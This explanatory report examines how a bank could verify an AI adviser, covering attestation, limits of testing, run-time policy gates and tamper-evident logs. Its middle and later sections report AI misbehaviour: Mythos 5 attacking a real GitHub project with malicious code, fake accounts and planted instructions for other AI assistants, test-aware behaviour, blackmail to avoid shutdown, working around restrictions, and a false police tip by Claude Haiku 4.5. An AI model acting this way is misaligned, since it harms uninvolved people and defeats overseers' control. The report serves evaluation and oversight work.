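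The bank could collect such prompts on the day it tests its adviser and repeat them every morning. This would catch many of the hidden swaps that a hash of the provider's model name misses. It would also flag harmless changes, such as new graphics processors. The bank could not use it to check whether the model it first tested was the one the supplier had advertised.

### Proving how a model was trained

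A buyer might also want evidence that the supplier trained a model on the data it names. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this in principle, but the prover has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about ten days, and the bank's model is hundreds of times larger, so Liang and colleagues prove a test score instead.

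Attested hardware adds far less overhead here too. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the enclave hashes each training example as it reads it and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order, because training software normally shuffles the data. Fine-tuning the Llama model with 8 billion weights took 262 minutes with these measurements and 258 without. Training a small model, GPT-2, from scratch took about 6% longer with them.

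This lets the bank connect its example answers with its model file without having to trust whoever signed the provenance record. It is also much easier than having outsiders repeat the training, though neither method can show whether the examples were any good. It may be less practical for the largest language models, whose training runs are spread over hundreds or thousands of processors. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight protected GPUs took 10 to 13% longer, but they did not measure traffic between machines.

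### What remains on trust

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the hardware maker. In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues rely on Amazon, which both makes the hardware and owns the servers. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that a reader can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the weights and the secret test in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

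Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the isolation of such processors, so readers of an attestation also need to check that the machine had current security fixes. Physical access is another problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone taps the memory connections or swaps a GPU, but a provider that runs the model in its own building has this access and a motive to cheat.

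The test code must also measure the model properly, since a program that ignored the model and always returned 100% would still get a valid signature. Because the test is secret, users see only its hash and depend on the auditor and the regulator to have read the code properly. Even a sound test may reveal little about how the model behaves later.

The scheme also does not guarantee that bad results will become public. The server's owner can switch off an enclave at any time, and Schnabl and colleagues leave such interruptions out of their security model. A provider could presumably stop audits that were going badly and let a good one finish. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring providers to register each audit before it starts and to explain any that end without a score.

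The last assumption is that the rest of the served system, and not only its weights, matches what was tested. Like a signature on the weights, an attestation of the model does not cover the adviser's hidden instructions, document index or answer filters if these sit outside the enclave. The changes to Grok's instructions, for example, altered the served system without altering its weights.

The bank could put the instructions, the index and the filter inside the enclave and include their hashes in the signed statement. Each rebuild of the index would then require a new audit. Tools that fetch live information are harder to cover, because the bank can attest the code that looks up today's mortgage rates but cannot fix in advance what that code will return.

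## What does a passed test say about later behaviour?

If the bank can prove that the adviser it runs is the one it tested, and that nobody rigged the test or hid a bad run, it knows how the adviser answered one set of questions. To predict how the adviser will answer customers next month, the bank has to assume that the test was large enough to reveal the failures it cares about, and that customers' questions resemble the test questions.

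### How much a clean test can rule out

Take the most favourable case, in which the bank draws its test questions at random from those customers really ask, and the adviser makes no serious mistake on any of them. If its true rate of serious mistakes is *p*, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is very close to

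**3/n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.1%. That sounds low, but it allows up to 10,000 serious mistakes in ten million uses. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy audited, with its 12,000 queries a day, would reach ten million uses in a little over two years.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. To get the limit down to one mistake in ten million uses, the bank would need about 30 million clean answers, three times the number of uses it wants to vouch for. Random testing is therefore impractical for ruling out rare failures, though it works well for finding common ones.

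The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 answers came from 30 questions, each asked 100 times. If the adviser always handles a given question the same way, well or badly, the bank has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. A reader who sees only "3,000 trials, no failures" would not know this, so the evidence record should also give the number of distinct questions.

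### When customers ask something else

Even a large, independent sample gives the wrong limit if real use differs from the test. Suppose the bank's 3,000 test questions are about ordinary loans and savings, but 2% of real questions come from people in a debt crisis, and the adviser gives seriously bad advice in 10% of those cases. The adviser could pass the test without a single failure, but its overall rate of serious mistakes would be 0.2%, twice the limit, or 20,000 mistakes in ten million uses.

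Smaller differences matter too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

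Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that succeeds on 97% of independent tries will succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. But a bank needs this consistency because its thousands of customers ask the same thing repeatedly and in different words. It should be especially careful with smaller, cheaper models. All 12 representative models scored at least 98.5% when one success in several attempts was enough, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

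These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a loan adviser may never need to interpret images.

### Mythos 5 and the real GitHub project

A model's later behaviour can differ much more from its behaviour in a test when it works alone on a long task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and that it had internet access and its cyber safeguards were turned off.

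In the worst run, the model attacked a real open-source project on GitHub that was unrelated to the challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI discovered the attack after its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

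AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten. AISI cautions that the public does not get these models with the safeguards off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

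The follow-up experiments bear more directly on what a passed test shows about later behaviour. On a long task, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the situation.

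With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked every time. The model would have passed a test that only asked it questions. The bank would probably face the same problem if it turned its adviser into an agent that can approve loans. Correct answers about lending rules would be weak evidence that the agent follows those rules halfway through a difficult case.

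Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

### One model, several failure rates

The measured rate for Mythos 5 varied greatly with the set-up. Anthropic's replay result in the table comes from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

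| Situation | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Original challenge, on the live internet | Took some unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind | Tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs |
| Anthropic's replay from one point in the incident | Started the GitHub attack in 83% of runs |
| AISI's replay from just before the attack, with 16 edits | Attacked in every run |
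| The same, with an added section telling it not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%) |

The rows measure slightly different things, and some variation is expected because a replay begins with much of the attack already prepared. In the last row, a plain instruction helped a great deal, although with only 25 runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Still, none of these figures would predict the others well, even though the model was the same throughout.

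Low scores were no better at predicting later behaviour. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, Mythos 5.1 tried to in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. A gate with a limit of 1% would have let all three through. Yet all three frequently continued the attack when Järviniemi and colleagues put them into the replay. Agents in real use also often continue from a summary of earlier work, so this situation is worth testing.

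The reason for a pass also matters. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5's obstacles included trouble getting an email account. A model that stops because an attack is difficult may carry on when it becomes easy. Opus 5.5, which also scored 0%, mostly cited harm or the limits of its task. That is more reassuring, as far as one can trust a model's account of its reasons, but Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness that it might be in a test.

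### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test it recognises than it would elsewhere. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the 100 scenarios were testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's more recent models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

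A simulated test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated while it was attacking a real person, and its reasons for saying so were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has stated that nothing is real.

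*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. Each model classified 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, but they used different transcripts and questions.

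Recognising a test when asked differs from thinking of it unprompted, and rates of unprompted recognition vary widely. Li and colleagues cite two figures from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down.

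### Does recognition change what models do?

The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The requests themselves could explain both behaviours, since an obviously harmful request looks like a test and deserves a refusal. But the paper also cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

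*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were in a test. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of test. A model has little reason to answer a maths problem differently if it knows the problem comes from a benchmark, but it might have reason to act differently if it knows that a chance to misbehave is a trap.

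According to the same paper, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

More realistic tests may help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably tell apart from real use. Newer models may do better, so a test may not stay convincing for long. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. The bank could easily require this at its gate, and a reader could then give less weight to a pass on a test that the model recognises nine times out of ten.

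### Training on questions like the test

A developer can also improve a score without improving much else. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of its models. They measured how often a model misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the results of further training Claude Sonnet 4.

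| Further training | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples similar to the test, all showing good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same approach, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice set without its final rewriting step | 19% |

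Training on examples similar to the test cut the rate to about 1%, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used this kind of training on the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods described below. A signed record of Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score would have been accurate, but it would have misled a customer who took it as a sign of general good behaviour.

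Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. They still think it sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one attack. If the bank finds that a certain phrase makes its adviser reveal its hidden instructions, it can reasonably train the adviser on that phrase and repeat the test.

The model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like examples and the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored about the same, so their test records would look alike. With an accurate provenance record listing the training data, a reader could tell which score to discount.

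### Training steps that do change behaviour

The advice set is also the best evidence for the other side of the argument, because it shows that a training step can have effects well beyond the cases it covers. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. In the tests, the model itself faced the dilemma and had to act. Training on the advice set still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests. Among the models compared, the one trained on the advice set also had the best overall result for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

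The design supports a causal reading. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of the same model that differed in their further training. They chose models whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned about it from that publication. They also removed individual steps in preparing the advice set to see which mattered. Leaving out a revision of the users' questions raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 2%, which could be chance. The rate rose to 19% when they left out the last step, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

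In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training also gave a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

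A signed record from Anthropic that a new model had gone through these steps would be some evidence about how the model behaves. But these results come from one company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. A model might also recognise that the audits are tests. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

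### What the record has to specify

A vague record of the step is of little use. "We trained the model on ethical advice" would be true of both the version that misbehaved 1% of the time and the one that misbehaved 19%. To distinguish them, the record would have to show that the final rewrite took place and which principles it followed.

The same goes for filtering training data, a popular control because software can easily check it. The 10,000 test-like examples in the table had all passed a filter that used a language model to remove any example where the assistant misbehaved. An attestation that every example showed good behaviour would have been accurate, as far as the filter worked, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. A filter based on the company's existing scoring model for answers did even worse. Filtering might do much more for other problems, such as keeping dangerous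 knowledge out of a model, but that needs separate experiments.

The bank's data rule requires an author's name and a review date for every example answer, but nobody has shown that this improves the adviser's advice. To test this, the bank could train one version with the unreviewed examples and another without them, then compare the two on new questions from real customers. If the true rates of bad advice were 4% and 2%, the bank would need about 1,140 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also train each version several times, because two training runs can differ by chance.

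Until the bank does this, a signed record that every example has an author and a review date is evidence that the data is orderly, but little evidence about the advice. A record of a process step supports a claim about behaviour only as far as someone has tested the link between the two. Kutasov and colleagues tested the link between ethical-advice training and a few kinds of misconduct in a few Claude models. Even a perfect record of the same training, signed by the bank's supplier, would not show that the adviser gives sound advice about mortgages.

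## What can run-time rules and logs guarantee?

The bank can limit what the adviser is able to do, as well as try to predict what it will do. Suppose the bank turns the adviser into an agent that can make payments, send emails and update customers' records. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "pay 4,000 euros to this account". A gate holds each request while a policy engine checks it against the bank's rules. The engine allows the request, denies it or sends it to a person.

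A gate can guarantee that a rule about payments holds whatever the model does, provided every payment has to pass through the gate. A forbidden payment won't go out even if the model is badly trained or is following instructions that a fraudster hid in an email. Testing can't give this guarantee, because it only estimates how often a model will misbehave.

Telling the model a rule is much weaker than enforcing it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction in the prompt makes a violation less likely but does not stop the agent from committing one. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked 12% of the time even when explicitly instructed not to, a failure rate that a bank would not accept in a limit on payments.

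### A limit on payments

The rule "no payment above 10,000 euros without approval" limits each payment but not their sum, so an agent could send 9,000 euros a hundred times. A rule over the whole history would prevent this, such as "payments made without approval may not total more than 10,000 euros in a day". The table applies both rules to the same five requests, assuming that nobody approves the ones sent to a person for approval.

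| Proposed payment | Single-payment rule | Day's total if it goes out | Daily-total rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | Allow | €4,000 | Allow |
| €5,000 | Allow | €9,000 | Allow |
| €3,000 | Allow | €12,000 | Send to a person |
| €9,000 | Allow | €18,000 | Send to a person |
| €1,000 | Allow | €10,000 | Allow |

Under the single-payment rule, 22,000 euros leave the bank without anyone's approval. Under the daily-total rule, 10,000 do.

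The bank can prove that the daily limit holds. The total starts at zero, and the gate lets an unapproved payment through only if the new total is at most 10,000 euros. So the total stays within the limit, however many payments the agent tries to make. The proof does not depend on the model, so the bank does not need millions of test payments to support it.

The rule's exact wording still matters. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay 10,000 euros just before and another 10,000 just after. If the bank runs several agents, they need a shared total, and the engine has to handle their payments one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each propose a payment of 3,000 euros when the total is 6,000. Both checks would give 9,000, both payments would go out, and the real total would be 12,000. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness in the software they use as an example,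 which updates its shared records with a delay and may miss violations when many agents act at once.

Neither rule covers what the adviser writes. If a customer in a debt crisis asks about taking a second loan and the adviser recommends it, no money moves, so the gate has nothing to check.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and what it is about to do. It has no information about what the program will do later, or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that a monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

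- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties because they require that some specified bad thing never happens. The term is narrower than everyday safety, since the bad thing must be recognisable from the steps themselves. Schneider's simplest example is "no message after reading a file", for which the monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file. For the daily payment limit, it has to store one number.

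| Rule for the bank's agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No email to outsiders after opening a customer's file | Yes | The gate can store the fact that the agent opened the file, then stop the email |
| Every complaint gets an answer eventually | No | However long the delay, an answer could still come |
| Every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours | No, though it can report a breach | The gate cannot stop the clock |
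| A customer's postcode never affects the advice | No | A check would need the answers that the same customer would have received with other postcodes |
| No harmful advice | Only with a separate test for harm | The request contains the text, not its effect on the customer |

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) later refined the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

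A bank can sometimes replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one. For example, it could withhold postcodes from the adviser, although other details might still reveal where a customer lives. Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless behaviour. At the extreme, a gate that blocks everything satisfies every safety property but makes the agent useless.

For harmful advice, the bank could add a classifier, a model that scores each answer for likely harm. The gate can then enforce the rule "no answer goes out unless the classifier scores it below 0.2". This guarantees that every answer sent scored below 0.2, but some may still be harmful because the classifier makes mistakes. The bank has to estimate how often that happens by testing, which brings the usual difficulties of predicting behaviour from a test.

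Actions can raise the same problem as advice. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free up disk space. It misreads the folder name "active" and deletes the only usable backups. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid, so an ordinary policy engine would allow the deletion.

He and Yu propose a panel of AI validators, built on different models, that vote on each change before it happens. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the panel reduced the rate of unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3%, and typically took between one and a half and four seconds. This is a useful improvement, but it was measured on constructed cases, and the figures leave out scenarios that the researchers classed as ambiguous. The validators may also miss the same problems, which is why He and Yu insist on a mix of models.

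### Every route has to pass the gate

The proof of the payment limit assumed that no payment could avoid the gate. Security engineers call a monitor that meets this condition a "reference monitor". According to *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the idea dates from 1972, and such a monitor gets control at every relevant event, blocks violations and is protected from tampering. The third requirement means that the bank's agent must not be able to edit the rules or the stored total. The gate should also read the amount from the payment order itself, since the agent's description could be wrong.

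Finding every route can take a lot of work. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule has to cover them all. At the bank, money might leave through refunds and standing orders as well as ordinary payments. Still, engineers have connected a limited number of systems, and they can find the routes by inspecting those connections. This is easier than determining how a model will behave in every possible conversation.

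Run-time restrictions can still fail because of configuration mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected, so nothing enforced the restriction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a search of transcripts from tests inside the company's own sandbox. The search found no model breaking through the boundary to reach off-limits outside resources, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

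Kaptein and colleagues accept that an agent able to write and run its own code may act in ways their engine never observes, so the bank would also have to confine that code. They assume that agents do not plan around the rules, which they considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026. This assumption matters less for the payment limit than for rules that rely on detecting suspicious patterns. An agent trying to get around the daily total still cannot exceed it, but it might cause harm through a series of steps that no rule forbids.

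The bank also has to decide what happens when the policy engine fails. If payments continue unchecked, the guarantee doesn't hold during an outage. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend blocking all actions by default during an outage wherever regulation requires the guarantee.

### Three designs and how far anyone has tested them

*Policy Cards* is one of several recent designs for run-time rules. It proposes machine-readable files of permitted and forbidden actions. Kaptein and colleagues offer a general theory, and *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds and tests a working engine.

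| Design | What it encodes | Evaluation | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy Cards* | Who may do what, to which object and under which conditions | Example cards passed a format check; no experiment on agents' behaviour | Whether inputs such as a fraud-risk score are right |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Rules over the agent's identity, its steps so far, its next step and records shared between agents | No experiments | How likely a violation really is, and how much risk to accept |
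| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Allow, review or deny, with specified types of evidence for some actions | 60,000 synthetic cases and 150 labelled by people | Whether the organisation's rules are lawful or wise |

The example in *Policy Cards* closest to the bank's agent is a card for a payments assistant. It allows payments of up to 2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer has passed an identity check, the device is trusted and the fraud-risk score is below 0.70. It requires a person to handle any payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and it denies any payment that matches a sanctions list.

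None of the three payment rules printed in the paper covers a payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee with a low risk score, so the result would depend on what the engine does when no rule applies. The card also sets an alert for more than three payments in an hour, but the printed rules don't limit their total. A format check finds neither gap because the card is well formed.

The paper suggests that agents could read and apply their own cards. Kaptein and colleagues would call this voluntary compliance, because the agent can skip the check. They argue that only a check the agent cannot avoid gives a verifiable guarantee.

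In their own framework, each rule returns a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the next step is to be a violation. If rule *j* returns π*ⱼ*, the combined score is

**v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)**

The combined score is the chance that the step breaks at least one rule, if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.40, so many low scores can together block a step. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also acknowledge that current scores indicate how serious a concern is and do not match measured violation rates. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose product serves as their example, so independent trials would be especially useful. The bank does not need probabilities for yes-or-no rules, such as the payment limit.

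Mohsenzadegan and colleagues have the most data. In VeriWeave, a denial overrides a review, a review overrides an approval, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. This would close the gap in the payments card. On the 60,000 synthetic cases, the engine was right 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped or sent for review. A simpler system based on job roles wrongly allowed about half of all cases. But the correct answers came from the same kind of rules VeriWeave was built to apply, so the result mostly shows that the software works as designed.

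The 150 cases are a harder test because two people labelled them independently, without seeing the software's decisions. They agreed on every case: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave allowed none of the 70 cases they would have reviewed or denied, although this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. It also sent 30 of the 80 cases they would have allowed for review.

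Two widely used policy engines with equivalent rules made the same number and type of errors, so the excess caution probably came from the rules rather than the software. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better, matching the human labels in 146 of the 150 cases and wrongly allowing none.

This does not make the language model a substitute for the gate. The model had a clean record in testing but could still fail on the next case, while an explicit denial in VeriWeave takes priority every time the rule matches. The model might be more useful for suggesting which rules are too cautious. Both approaches are fast enough, with VeriWeave taking about 10 milliseconds per decision and the language model 1.3 seconds.

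### What does human approval add?

A person can notice that a permitted payment makes no sense, but the gate can guarantee only that an authorised person approved it. That person can satisfy the rule by clicking "approve" without reading.

Needless reviews make this more likely. Of the 150 cases, VeriWeave would have sent 50 to people, and 30 of those needed no review. If the bank's agents proposed 12,000 actions a day and the engine sent 5% to a person, staff would receive 600 requests a day, which would take 20 hours to review at two minutes each. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving carelessly. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking queue length and the share of unnecessary reviews as part of the control.

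The approval also has to apply to a specific action. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example rules blocks a high-risk agent's external action if no human approval appears among the agent's earlier steps. As written, one approval would satisfy the rule for every later external action in the same task. The bank could prevent this by tying each approval to the hash of one payment order and accepting it only once.

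Reviewers also need the history. Someone who sees only the third payment in the table, for 3,000 euros, has little reason to object, so the request should show the 9,000 euros already paid. Time matters too, and *SARC* (2026), a related framework, includes a review queue that accounts for how long an action remains reversible.

None of these designs comes with a measurement of how often reviewers catch a bad request during a normal working day. The bank could measure this by mixing invented bad requests into the queue, with their payments disabled, and counting how many its staff reject.

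### What a hash-chained log shows

A gate naturally produces a log of each request, the rules that applied and the decision. To reveal later edits, software can link the entries in a hash chain. VeriWeave calculates the hash of entry *i* as

**hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)**

where R*ᵢ* is the content of the entry, h*ᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the entry before it, and ∥ means joining the two together. Suppose entry 2 records a payment of 9,000 euros and somebody changes it to 900. The stored hash of entry 2 no longer matches its content. If the culprit recalculates that hash, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash includes the old one, and so on to the end of the log.

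Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash and produce a consistent false history. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require the latest hash to be signed or stored where that person cannot change it. If the bank sent the latest hash to its auditor every hour, an insider could rewrite at most the last hour of the log undetected. The auditor could also use its copy to detect whether someone had cut off the end of the log.

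The chain protects only what the software wrote down, and as with signatures, a valid hash does not make an entry true. The chain also doesn't reveal events that were never logged. If a payment bypassed the gate, or a programmer forgot to log refunds, every hash still matches. The bank can look for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent record, such as its payment ledger. If the ledger shows 412 payments by the agent and the log shows 409, three payments need explaining.

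An organisation that uses another company's agent may receive only logs of past actions, with no way to hold an action before it happens. Rules applied to those logs can raise an alarm about an action but cannot prevent it.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An alarm also requires a person or software to examine the records. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

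Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police department called this delay unacceptable. Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test and added another validation step for future tests.

The incident was one of several in Anthropic's 9 October report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, writes that most were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House on those involving government agencies and notified each agency.

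Claude's instructions for the web-page task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is a matter of judgement that a policy engine could not have settled. A rule against submitting any forms on real websites would have been much easier to enforce, and a gate applying it to every route to the web would have stopped the tip. It would also have made the exercise less realistic, as stricter rules usually do.

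A clearer instruction would not have been enough. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* (2026) describes another case from the report, in which the same model had instructions to fill in a form without submitting it. The model submitted the form anyway because it wrongly predicted that a confirmation page would follow. A gate that blocked the submission would have worked whatever the model predicted.

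The delay in finding the tip was a failure of oversight, not of recording. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' work and could later establish what Claude had written. A hash chain would not have shortened the delay, because nobody had altered the record.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip, and found incidents dating back to April. But the review concentrated on cybersecurity tests, so it did not at first cover the transcript of the false tip. ITmedia reports that the company only later extended the review to other tests that used real websites.

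Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. Reading them at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a full working year, so software has to do most of the reading, and it can miss things or look for the wrong ones.

Anthropic's response included controls that act before harm occurs. It suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. A gate can enforce this simple rule completely. The company has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protection depends on how well the classifier recognises such behaviour.

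For its own agent, the bank could have software check every log entry within an hour and send unusual ones to a named employee. The bank should record when that person opened each alert and what they decided. An auditor could use these times to see how long problems remain unnoticed, which an intact hash chain cannot show.

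## Do attested processes lead to safer results?

The bank can prove that its payment limit holds, but most of its other controls are only meant to make harm less likely, and somebody has to measure whether they do. Paul and Nandy's faster audits saved auditors' time, but nobody measured whether they reduced harm. Other industries have certified organisations for much longer than AI companies have signed attestations, and researchers there have compared certified organisations with uncertified ones on results such as deaths, insurance claims and security holes.

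### Security habits and security holes

OpenSSF Scorecard rates public software projects from 0 to 10 on security practices, such as reviewing code before merging it. As in governance-as-code, software does the checking. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The scores explained only 9 to 12% of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities.

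In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) found the opposite in a study of 146,951 npm packages, compared with 2,422 in the earlier study. They also counted known vulnerabilities in each project's whole repository and in the outside packages it used, while the earlier study counted only those reported for the package itself.

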